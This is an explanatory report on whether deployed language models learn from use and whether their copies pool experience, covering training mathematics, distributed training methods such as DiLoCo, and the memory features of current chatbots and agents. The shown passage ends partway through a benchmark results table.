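# Continual learning in deployed language models and the claim that AI copies pool their experience

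## What does it mean for a language model to learn, and what is claimed about its copies?

Companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text and practice tasks, and then release them. After release, the models usually serve users without learning anything lasting from them. This arrangement lacks continual learning, which means gaining lasting skill and knowledge from a stream of new experience without losing older knowledge. Continual learning bears on the common claim that when one copy of an AI system learns something, every copy knows it.

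Suppose that on Monday a user asks a chatbot how to sort a table with some software library, and the answer contains a command that the library removed a year ago. The user points this out, and every later answer in that conversation has the right command. On Tuesday a different user asks the same question and gets the old command again. As Riemer and Peter (2025) explain in *AI doesn’t really ‘learn’*, a user cannot correct the model in a way that carries over to its answers to other users. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) reports a common perception that these applications learn on the job, and Riemer and Peter note that chatbots often state confidently that they do.

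A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. The weights determine how the model responds to any input. During training, a developer changes the weights using data or rewards. During deployment, the model serves users. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model. A popular chatbot runs many copies at once, all from the same weights, and Monday's user and Tuesday's user each had a separate copy.

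Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the mathematics, which in simplified form is:

*p* = *F*(*θ*, *x*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for the model's input text, and *p* for a list of probabilities, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software draws a token at random according to *p*, adds it to *x*, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. *x* has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares this window to working memory. Krishnamurthy gives a typical size of about 100,000 tokens, though several models have windows of one to two million, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news outlet Transformer.

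After training, *θ* stays fixed, so a user can change only *x*. Monday's correction became part of *x* for the rest of that conversation, which is why the later answers improved. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning improvement within a session that comes from the text in the context window and leaves the weights unchanged. Tuesday's conversation began with a fresh *x* and the same *θ*, and the mistake came back. The software blogger Simon Willison compares a model to a stateless function, which is code that keeps no record of earlier calls. Each new conversation runs independently of all earlier ones, whether they were with the same user or someone else.

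### From pretraining to the next model

A language model starts with random weights. In pretraining, the developer has it predict the next token in a huge body of text. OpenAI gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which an untrained network completes at random and a trained one completes with "right", "around" or "back". The error on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the error is near zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. From the error, the training software computes a gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that would most reduce the error on the current text. It adjusts the weights slightly in that direction and moves on to the next batch. Krishnamurthy puts the total for a modern model at 1 to 20 trillion tokens.

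A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so later stages of training change the same weights further. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model on new data, such as sample answers from a particular field. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) describes a version in which the model produces several responses to a prompt, human reviewers judge them on criteria such as helpfulness and accuracy, and their judgements guide the training. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer instead.

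Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, at many points during training, and one of them becomes the product. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the steps as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen before evaluation, safety testers examine the same model that users get, but that model doesn't learn from its users. In the essay's example, an imaginary coding assistant repeats a mistake on a customer's code even after a hundred corrections. Transformer notes that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights either.

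Conversations with users can still change a model later, through further training. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless users opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. By default, it does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs, which excludes much of the work where on-the-job experience would be most useful. A correction a user makes on Monday may therefore reach everyone eventually, if the user has not opted out, OpenAI selects that conversation, and training on it along with much other data changes the model's answer.

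Such a change would arrive with a later checkpoint or a successor model. OpenAI's *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) described each new generation of its models as trained from scratch on a new dataset. A developer can also train an existing model further. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a recipe that mixes a little of the old text in with the new. Models of up to 10 billion weights trained this way absorbed the new material with almost no loss of the old. Either way, the developer decides when the learning happens, and the copy that received the correction plays no part in it.

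### Three claims about copies

People who say that AI copies share what they learn may mean any of three things, and two of them are true.

One claim is that once a model has a skill, it can be copied along with that skill without further learning. *Edition 15* of a newsletter on the AI industry (Patience, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Anyone who downloads those weights gets every skill that Meta trained into them. The original learning is the expensive part. Krishnamurthy estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took $100 million and 100 days on 25,000 graphics processors. People can't copy skills this way, so a surgeon's tenth student takes about as long to train as the first.

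Another claim is that copies of a model pool their experience, so that what one copy learns becomes available to all of them. Pooling works during training. Many copies process different texts or attempt different tasks at the same time, the software combines their gradients into one update, and every copy continues from the updated weights. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, refers to this mechanism when he says that digital systems can share knowledge far faster than people can.

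The disputed claim is that deployed copies of a model pool what they learn on the job, so that a correction one user makes on Monday would carry over to another user's conversation on Tuesday. This does not follow from the facts about copying and training. A million copies can have the same skill because they run from the same file. For them all to learn from a million different jobs, each would have to turn its experience into a lasting change, and something would have to carry that change to the others. A workforce of identical experts is already remarkable, but it would be considerably more powerful if each member's work taught all the others overnight, and some arguments that AI could be catastrophic rely on such pooling.

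### Where experience can end up

The formula above limits the options. New experience has to change either *x* or *θ*, since nothing else enters the calculation.

Text can enter *x* during the session or from external memory, which is notes or records stored outside the model that software later puts back into the context window. Chatbots that seem to remember a user work this way, with software inserting information from a separate database into the prompt. Such notes can help a copy that didn't write them, and even a different model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) with frozen weights on 97 tasks. The model Mistral Large succeeded on about 6% of single attempts without memory, and on 29% when it read a store of experience built by another model, Sonnet.

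One way to update *θ* is to leave the original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook and says one such adapter takes up no more memory than a short iPhone video. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. The other way is to change the shared weights themselves, which is ordinary training.

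| Where the experience goes | What changes | How long it lasts | Which copies benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text of the current session | Until the session ends or the text no longer fits | Only the copy running that session |
| External memory | Notes or records outside the model | Until someone deletes or overwrites them | Any copy with access to the records; in consumer chatbots, usually the same user's later sessions |
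| Adapter | A small set of added weights | As long as its owner keeps using it | Copies that run with that adapter |
| Shared weights | The model itself | Until further training alters it or a new model replaces it | Every copy that runs from the new checkpoint |

Only a change to the shared weights fits the claim that every copy knows what one has learned, and this kind of change is also the slowest to make. Text in the context window takes effect at once. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, bases a training method on this contrast. It treats the context as "fast" weights that absorb the details of a task and the parameters as "slow" weights that hold general ability. Mistakes in the weights are also harder to undo. Someone who finds a harmful document in an external memory can delete it, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern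 from the weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

### What a full solution would require

Writers disagree about whether a saved note counts as learning. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, the updating of weights, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative likewise distinguishes continual learning from memory features. Hou and colleagues take a wider view. They argue that older research assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights store the results, and that gradients drive the changes. They attribute these assumptions to the setting in which the field developed and do not treat them as part of the goal. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also defines continual learning by its result, as performance that improves over time through accumulated experience while useful earlier abilities survive.

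The wider definition suits the question of copies better, because a user who gets the right command on Tuesday has no reason to care whether the model used a saved note or updated weights. But the definition needs a demanding test, or a chatbot that saves a user's name would count as learning.

A full solution would have to produce lasting gains from few examples, across varied tasks, without forgetting. Hou and colleagues use persistence to distinguish learning from other improvements, since a search through many candidate answers can improve the reply to one question without changing the system. The number of examples matters because a job rarely supplies thousands of graded repetitions, and Monday's user made only one correction. Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how much a learner improves from each example or attempt. Training a network on something new can also badly damage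 its earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) shows how to put numbers on some of this. A learner goes through *K* stages in a fixed order, and after each stage the researchers test it on the material of every stage. Write *R*(*i*, *j*) for its accuracy on stage *j* after it has finished stage *i*, with *i* = 0 for the model before any update. Two averages then matter:

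- Backward transfer is the average of *R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*) over all stages before the last. If a model scores 80% on finance questions just after studying them and 60% at the end of the sequence, finance contributes −20 points. A negative average is a measure of forgetting.
- Forward transfer is the average of *R*(*k*−1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*) over all stages after the opening one. It measures how far earlier stages have prepared the learner for material that it has not yet studied.

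The same paper compared eight methods on one small model, and its results show why varied tasks belong in the definition. Methods that rewrite the prompt fitted each new stage quickly and then did worse on later ones. Methods based on distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, built up knowledge steadily but struggled to replace outdated facts. Keeping knowledge and replacing it are competing demands, because a learner should keep what it knows when it moves to a new field but overwrite the old belief, and leave everything around it alone, when a fact changes. Monday's correction requires overwriting, so a method could do very well on tests of forgetting and still fail that user.

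Some researchers think human-level learning requires more. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that a system would also have to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations will always need updating. If they are right, any model's weights will need to keep changing after deployment.

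Even if continual learning were fully solved for a single copy, pooling experience across copies would remain an open problem. Suppose each user's copy could learn durably from that user and stored the results in its own adapter. Monday's user would always get the right command from then on, but Tuesday's user would still get the old one, because the two copies would be running on different weights. Pooling what they learned would require a way to combine their separate changes.

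## How can copies of a network combine what each has learned?

The simplest way to combine separate changes to a network's weights is to average them, and the best-known argument about AI copies depends on this. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes thousands of identical digital agents that go through thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. He says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

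Hinton said in a May 2023 lecture that digital computers can run exactly the same computation on physically different machines, according to *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. A given weight, or connection strength, therefore has the same effect in every copy of a network. If training on one copy's data calls for raising a weight from 2.4 to 2.5, every other copy can make the same change and get the same benefit. Brains can't share learning this way. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that a full list of Bartlett's connection strengths would be no use to him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and connect up differently. People have to teach by example and explanation instead, which Hinton's abstract calls "a slow and painful process".

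Hinton also quantifies the difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. He told Bartlett that a sentence holds perhaps 100 bits, and that two people in conversation exchange about 10 bits a second while digital copies exchange trillions. In the same interview, he called the copies billions of times better than people at sharing information. He put the figure at millions in his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, given the same month, and in a clip from a conversation that the University of Manitoba (2026) published.

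The figure for humans is fairly reliable. In a 2023 lecture at the University of Oxford, the computer scientist Neil Lawrence estimated that speech conveys about 2,000 bits a minute, or 33 a second, and a threefold difference hardly affects the comparison. The figure of trillions of bits for AI copies is more doubtful, and testing it requires examining what the copies exchange.

### Averaging at every step

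Developers call the standard method data-parallel training. One step of it goes as follows:

1. All *K* copies start with identical weights, *w*(*t*). (These are the weights written *θ* earlier.)
2. The training software gives each copy a different batch of examples.
3. Each copy makes predictions on its batch, and the software computes from the errors a gradient for that copy, *g*ₖ(*w*(*t*)).
4. The machines exchange these gradients over a network and average them.
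5. Every copy applies the same averaged update, so all of them have identical weights again.

As a formula:

*w*(*t*+1) = *w*(*t*) − *η* · (1/*K*) · Σ *g*ₖ(*w*(*t*))

The sum runs over the *K* copies, and the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because a gradient points in the direction that increases the error fastest. Hinton describes the same procedure in a podcast clip on CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, where each copy computes a change and all of them apply the average.

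The average has a simple meaning. Let *F*ₖ(*w*) be the average error on copy *k*'s batch. If the batches are equally large, the average error on all the data together is

*F*(*w*) = (1/*K*) · Σ *F*ₖ(*w*)

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient of *F* is (1/*K*) · Σ *g*ₖ(*w*), the same average the copies computed. If the batches differ in size, larger ones get proportionally more weight, as *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes.

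A thousand copies with a hundred examples each therefore make the same update, apart from rounding, as a single copy with all hundred thousand examples. This kind of pooling is training, with the arithmetic divided among many machines. A single copy could reach the same weights but would take far longer. The copies' weights all change together, and only once the average arrives, so it is slightly misleading to say that one copy learns something and then tells the others.

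### A worked example with two copies

A model with two weights shows how averaging affects an individual lesson. Its input *x* is a pair of numbers, and its prediction is *w*·*x*, the sum of each number multiplied by its matching weight. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is (prediction − target) · *x*. The weights start at (0, 0), and the learning rate *η* is 1.

Copy A gets the input (1, 0) with target 1, and copy B gets (0, 1), also with target 1. Both predict 0, so A's gradient is (−1, 0) and B's is (0, −1). The average is (−0.5, −0.5), and subtracting it from each copy's weights gives (0.5, 0.5).

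| | Weights | Prediction on A's example | Prediction on B's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A trains alone, one update | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B trains alone, one update | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| One averaged update | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two averaged updates | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ten averaged updates | (0.999, 0.999) | 0.999 | 0.999 |

After one averaged update, each copy has half-learned both lessons, including the one from data it never received, but has learned its own lesson less well than it would have alone. Further updates complete the learning, but each requires both examples again.

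The dilution grows with the number of copies. If each of *K* copies has a lesson that no other copy has, the prediction on any one of those lessons after *n* updates is 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ. With a thousand copies, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.001 after the first update and takes 693 updates to reach 0.5. Real lessons overlap, so common ones are learned much faster. But Monday's correction about the removed command might appear in only one session out of a very large number.

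A learning rate large enough to teach a rare lesson in one update is too large for lessons that many copies share. With *η* = 2, the two copies in the table would reach (1, 1) in a single update. But if both copies had the input (1, 0) with target 1, the averaged gradient would be (−1, 0), and the prediction would jump from 0 to 2, then back to 0, and so on forever.

Averaging also can't resolve conflicting targets. If A's target for the input (1, 0) is 1 and B's is 0, the prediction moves to 0.5 and stays there, which is wrong for both. The same conflict could arise if two customers' companies use different versions of a software library. The training data would have to include the version number for the model to give each customer a different answer.

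### Copies that train apart

Exchanging gradients at every step requires fast connections, and a single slow machine delays all the others. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let copies train separately for longer before combining the results.

McMahan and colleagues at Google wanted to train models on data from people's phones without collecting the data centrally, an approach they called federated learning. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones, each phone trains on its own data, and the server averages the weights that come back. If each phone takes one step on all its data, this is the same as averaging gradients, since averaging the new weights gives the same result as averaging the changes to the old ones. The two methods differ when each phone takes many steps before sending back its weights. In their experiments, this cut the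 number of communication rounds to between a tenth and a hundredth of what averaging after every step needed.

The two-weight model shows where the saving comes from. With a smaller learning rate, *η* = 0.1, copies that average after every step need 14 exchanges to get their predictions up to about 0.5. If each copy instead takes 50 steps alone and they then average once, they get to almost the same point with more computation but only one exchange. However long they train apart, one plain average can't take them past 0.5, because neither copy contributes anything towards the other's lesson.

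A gradient gives the right direction only for the weights at which it was computed. Once separate training has moved copies of a large network apart, the average of their weights may be a poor model even if each copy is good. McMahan and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by training two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on 600 examples that the other did not have. When the networks had started from different random weights, averaging them produced a bad model. When they had started from the same random weights, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone.

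This happens because a network's internal units have no fixed order, so swapping two of them along with their connections leaves its behaviour unchanged. Two networks with different starting weights may develop similar features in different units, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated numbers. Hinton's point about brains is an extreme version of the same problem. Researchers do merge separately fine-tuned models, but they generally choose ones derived from the same pretrained weights.

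Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, applied the federated idea to language models. DiLoCo stands for distributed low-communication training. Each copy trains alone for *H* steps, ideally on machines that sit close together, as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains, so that only the occasional exchange has to cross slow connections. The software then subtracts each copy's new weights from the weights it started with and averages the differences:

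Δ = (1/*K*) · Σ [*w*(*t*) − *w*ₖ(*t*+*H*)]

It treats Δ as a gradient and updates the shared weights with it, using momentum, which carries part of the previous updates into the next one. Plain averaging is the special case with no momentum and a step size of 1, and it gives a noticeably worse model. One reason may be that, in the toy case, a bigger step along Δ would take the copies past the halfway point where a plain average gets stuck. With eight copies, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of fully synchronised training with 500 times less communication.

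In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google DeepMind team trained copies that never wait for one another. Each copy sends pieces of its weights to a central synchroniser, which merges the pieces it has received, favouring copies that have processed more text, and sends back the result. A copy that breaks down drops out of the merge and catches up later. The team used eight copies to train a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary data-parallel training, and the method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The two approaches also performed alike at 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, 88% of the computing time went to useful training, compared with 58% for the ordinary method.

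The copies still have to combine their work regularly. When the synchroniser in one of the team's experiments went ahead as soon as one copy had reported, a smaller model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly so that several copies could contribute to each merge raised the score to 37.0. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes the problem as disagreement that builds up while copies train apart and returns to zero at each full synchronisation. If synchronisations fail, training can become unstable. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) also argues that communicating less makes the combined update worse, although it cites evidence that DiLoCo can match or beat data-parallel training with a fixed amount of computing. At the scales researchers have reported, infrequent synchronisation seems to do little harm, provided that it does happen.

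When a copy synchronises, its weights are replaced by the merged weights, which all the copies then share. It keeps what it learned only to the extent that those weights preserve it.

### What deployed copies lack

These methods need a training signal, hardware and software that compute gradients, regular synchronisation, and copies that start with the same weights. Deployed copies of a chatbot meet the last requirement because they all run from the same file, but companies normally run them without the other three.

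A training signal is anything from which software can calculate an error or a reward. In pretraining, the signal is the next token in the text. Conversations rarely provide such a clear signal. A developer could train the model to predict what Monday's user typed, but that would mostly teach it to write like an annoyed programmer. To teach it the right command, someone or something has to judge that the user was correct and turn the complaint into a training target. McMahan and colleagues chose tasks for which ordinary phone use supplies the answer, such as predicting the next word a person types or which photos they will delete. Some products have a comparable signal, such as whether users of the coding tool Cursor accept or reject its suggestions.

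Computing a gradient takes more than producing an answer, because the software has to keep intermediate results from the whole calculation and then work backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. The programs that serve chatbots skip these steps because they only have to produce the answer. Operators can run both kinds of work on the same machines, so the chips aren't the obstacle. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) cites several systems that schedule training and serving together, and addresses the problem that synchronising a model under training can compete with work for live users.

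Deployed copies also have no step for exchanging anything. If a company let each copy update its own weights during a conversation, the copies would diverge as they do between synchronisations in DiLoCo, but they would never be merged.

Federated learning comes closest to an exception, because the experience comes from people's everyday use of their phones, but a server still organises the learning into training rounds. McMahan and colleagues expected each phone to join only a small number of rounds a day, and only while it was charging and on unmetered wi-fi. In principle, their method could use experience from millions of devices to improve one shared model, but the pooling would happen when the developer ran a round, and a user's correction would have to wait until then.

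### How much experience is in a trillion bits?

Hinton's figure is about right for the amount of data that copies send. A model with a trillion weights has a gradient of a trillion numbers, which takes up 16 trillion bits in a common 16-bit format. But that much data can contain very little new information.

Consider a session of 10,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 possible tokens. The number of different sessions of that length is 100,000 multiplied by itself 10,000 times. Every copy already has the weights, so once the training procedure is fixed, the gradient depends only on the session, and identical sessions give identical gradients. There can be no more different gradients than there are different sessions. Picking out one of them takes at most

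10,000 × log₂(100,000) ≈ 166,000 bits

The gradient can therefore carry at most 166,000 bits of information about the session, plus a few more if the user rates the answer, even though it takes 16 trillion bits to store. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, a general result that processing data can't add information about its source. McMahan and colleagues use it to argue that a phone's update never contains more information than the data on the phone.

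The true figure is usually lower, because text is predictable. A token to which the model gave a one-in-four probability carries two bits of information for that model. If that were typical of the session, its 10,000 tokens would hold about 20,000 bits. The bound applies to text, and a session with images could hold more. It limits how much an update can reveal about the session, but not how much the update changes the model's behaviour, because even a single yes-or-no answer can change that a great deal.

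Large training runs take in a lot of information because they combine so many examples. A run of 20 trillion tokens, the top of Krishnamurthy's range, would process about 2.3 million tokens a second if it lasted the 100 days he gives for GPT-4. That is at most 38 million bits a second, or about 4.6 million if each token carries two bits of new information. Both figures are far below trillions, but the lower one is still more than 400,000 times the 10 bits a second that Hinton gives for conversation. His comparison therefore holds at roughly the "millions" in his Bristol abstract, or somewhat less, while the "billions" in his interview come from counting the size of the message.

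The transcript of the 10,000-token session would fit in about 21 kilobytes, and any copy with the same weights could compute the gradient from it. Sending the gradient instead saves computation, because the other copies don't have to study the session again. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so studying this session takes about 60,000 operations per weight, while applying a finished update takes about two. If a thousand copies each had a session of this length and shared only transcripts, every copy would have to study all thousand sessions to learn what it could learn by studying only its own and averaging its gradient with the others.

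People can also send information much faster than they can learn it. Someone can hand a colleague a thick textbook in a second, a rate far above 10 bits per second, but the colleague then needs months to learn its contents. Digital copies can skip those months because what one copy has learned works in all the others. Deployed copies with frozen weights can't do this. They can easily receive a transcript, but they have to reread it in every new session where they need it.

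## What does a deployed model keep from its use, and can copies share it as text?

A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so anything it picks up during a session exists only as text in the context window and intermediate results computed from that text. This is lost when the session ends, except for what a program saves. Many products now save notes, and some also pass one copy's notes to other copies.

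Monday's correction worked within its own session because of a step called attention. For each new token, the model compares the current position with every earlier token in the window and draws most heavily on those that score as relevant. Before the user objected, the model might have given the removed command a probability of 0.9, since that command appears often in its training text. With the objection in the window, the probability might drop to 0.01. Deleting the objection would bring it back to 0.9. Attention also lets a model copy a company's house style from a few sample letters, or follow a manual written after its training ended.

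Having the right text in its context window doesn't guarantee that a model can act on it. *Learning on the Job* cites results from a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests at an imaginary bank and normally has to search for the rules it needs. When researchers put the essential documents directly in the prompt, the best models still completed only about 40% of the tasks.

### The cost of a long context

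The obvious way to help a model remember more is to let the session go on for longer. A window of one to two million tokens holds roughly ten novels. But the computer has to keep intermediate results for every token in the window, or it would have to recalculate them at each step. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and keeps 2,048 numbers per token in each of them. In a 16-bit format, that comes to

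80 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 328 kilobytes per token

A model of this design would need about 33 gigabytes for a session of 100,000 tokens and 330 gigabytes for a million, more than twice the space its weights take up. All the sessions on a machine can share one set of weights, but each needs its own intermediate results because its text is different. If the model compares every token with all earlier ones, a text ten times as long needs ten times the memory and about a hundred times as many comparisons. Newer designs need less memory and fewer comparisons, but a long session still takes more resources than a short one.

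Long contexts can also make answers worse. The relevance scores in attention turn into shares that add up to 1. Suppose one token matters and its score is 10 points higher than that of *n* irrelevant tokens. Its share is then

*e*¹⁰ / (*e*¹⁰ + *n*)

The share is 96% with a thousand irrelevant tokens, 18% with a hundred thousand, and 2% with a million. The token's score would have to rise by 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length to keep its share constant. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and train on long texts, so their accuracy falls much less than this toy case suggests. They still have to distinguish the useful detail more sharply as the window fills.

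In a 2025 internal Anthropic test, agents searched for information over many steps. Clearing old material from the context window and letting the agents keep notes in files improved performance by 39%. The test made both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the shorter context.

### From a session to a note

In some products, the user decides what to write down from a session by telling the assistant to remember a fact. In others, the model decides, either as it works or afterwards. A useful note about Monday's correction would have to give the situation as well as the answer, such as "When sorting a table in version 3 of this library, use the new command, because version 3 removed the old one." Without the version number, the note would mislead anyone who still uses version 2.

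Models differ a great deal in how well they choose what to save. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out information it could already see.

The software then has to store the note. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a typical arrangement for Claude Managed Agents, a service on which developers build agents. Each session starts with a fresh context, but the developer can attach up to eight memory stores, each of which appears to the agent as a folder of text files. The agent reads and writes these files with the same tools it uses for any others. A store can hold up to 2,000 files of about 25,000 tokens each, or about 50 million tokens in total. A context window of a million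 tokens would hold 2% of a full store.

The agent therefore has to find the right note when it needs it, and it often fails. Lorica describes one system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six notes before seeing the task. It retrieved the right rule 40 of the 154 times a puzzle came back. Better organisation can help. On questions about company mergers that required facts from several documents, an agent with a structured wiki met 87% of the grading criteria, compared with 73% for an agent that only had search.

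When a session outgrows the model's context window, the model writes a summary and software replaces the long text with it, a process called compaction. The agent can then keep working, but anything missing from the summary is gone from the window. *Learning on the Job* cites Zahn and Chana (2026), who found that compaction lost 60% of the facts in an agent's context and dropped some constraints on its behavior without any sign of the loss. An agent whose user said "don't touch the production database" could lose that instruction halfway through a job. Saving important details to a file before compaction reduces the risk, provided the agent later opens the file.

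### What current assistants keep, and for whom

ChatGPT's memory has gone through several of these designs. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2024, it consisted of notes ChatGPT wrote during conversations, usually because the user had asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that these notes tended to go out of date, so someone who had mentioned a trip to Singapore might keep getting suggestions for it after going home. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which reviews a user's past chats and revises the notes. The 2026 version can rewrite a note about an upcoming trip as a record of a past one. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that on OpenAI's own tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

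Claude saves notes by topic as the user chats and keeps separate notes for each project. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion unless the user chooses to include them, and that owners of a company account can't view or edit a member's memories. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini keeps facts that users enter or ask it to remember, and can also draw on earlier chats. Subscribers can also connect other Google services to let it use their email, photos and YouTube history.

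All three companies attach these memories to the user's account. If Monday's user had memory switched on, the assistant might well give that user the right command next week, but Tuesday's user would still get the old one. The only way OpenAI describes for information in one user's account to reach other users is through training, which may use memories as well as chats, according to its *Memory in ChatGPT*.

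Products for teams let people share a model's notes. Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the chat program Slack, keeps notes for each channel, and everyone in the channel can read and correct them. From a public channel, it can also save notes for the whole workspace. In Anthropic's example, Claude saves a convention while working with the data engineers and can then use it when somebody asks a question in the analytics channel. If Monday's and Tuesday's users were colleagues, these shared notes could fix the problem. The notes don't reach other workspaces, and one-to-one conversations have separate notes.

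OpenAI launched something similar in April 2026. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a whole team can use and says they improve with use because they have memory and people can correct them in conversation.

| Product | What it keeps | Where it can use the notes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Details from chats, files and connected apps | The same user's later chats |
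| Claude memory | Notes by topic, and notes for each project | The same user's later chats and tasks |
| Gemini | Saved facts, past chats, data from connected Google services | The same user's later chats |
| Claude Tag in Slack | Notes for a channel or a workspace | Conversations with anyone in that channel or workspace |
| Claude Managed Agents | Text files in a memory store | Any session to which the developer attaches the store |

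### Agents that learn from one another's sessions

Claude Managed Agents goes furthest towards pooling. A developer can attach one memory store to many sessions, and what an agent writes to it in one session reaches the others. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that agents can use such stores to share what they have learned. It quotes a customer, the Japanese company Rakuten, whose agents made 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory.

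SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a further step, also called dreaming, on 6 May 2026. Unlike OpenAI's process of the same name, which works through one person's chats, Anthropic's can combine the experience of many agents. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a model reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions. It then merges duplicate notes, replaces outdated ones, adds new lessons and writes the result to a new store. This takes from minutes to a few hours. The old store is left unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and, if they choose, discard the new one.

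In this way, the agents share text about recurring mistakes, ways of working that several agents have arrived at, and preferences common to a team. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by the legal software company Harvey, because its agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools. Neither Harvey's figure nor Rakuten's comes with the underlying success rates or a description of the tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much agents in general gain. A sixfold rise could be from 10% to 60%, or from 1% to 6%. Dreaming was still a research preview in November 2026.

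A dream is structured roughly like a step of data-parallel training, but it combines sentences instead of gradients, and a model has to judge which sentences are right.

### A controlled test of learning from notes

*Learning on the Job* gives much more detail on how well such notes work. Its authors have an interest in the outcome because they work for The Memory Company, which sells Spark, the memory software they tested. But they have released their data and test software, and nearly all the benchmark's tasks are scored by checking the final state of a database.

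The benchmark is the one set in a bank. Another model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents, talk to the customer, and make the right changes to the bank's records. The researchers ran two models with frozen weights, Mistral Large and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Each attempted all 97 tasks once, then all of them again, until it had made four attempts at each. They compared three conditions:

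- In the baseline, the agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next.
- In the "experience" condition, the agent learned after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote a lesson from that. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not what to do.
- In the "instruction" condition, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, once, and could turn it into a rule.

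Every rule had the same form, giving a situation and the action to take in it. Each came with a question that a later agent might ask in that situation, and searches found rules mainly through these questions. The agent could write to memory only after the conversation ended, and in later conversations it had to decide for itself when to search.

| Model | Condition | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 |
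|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Baseline | 6.4% | 13 |
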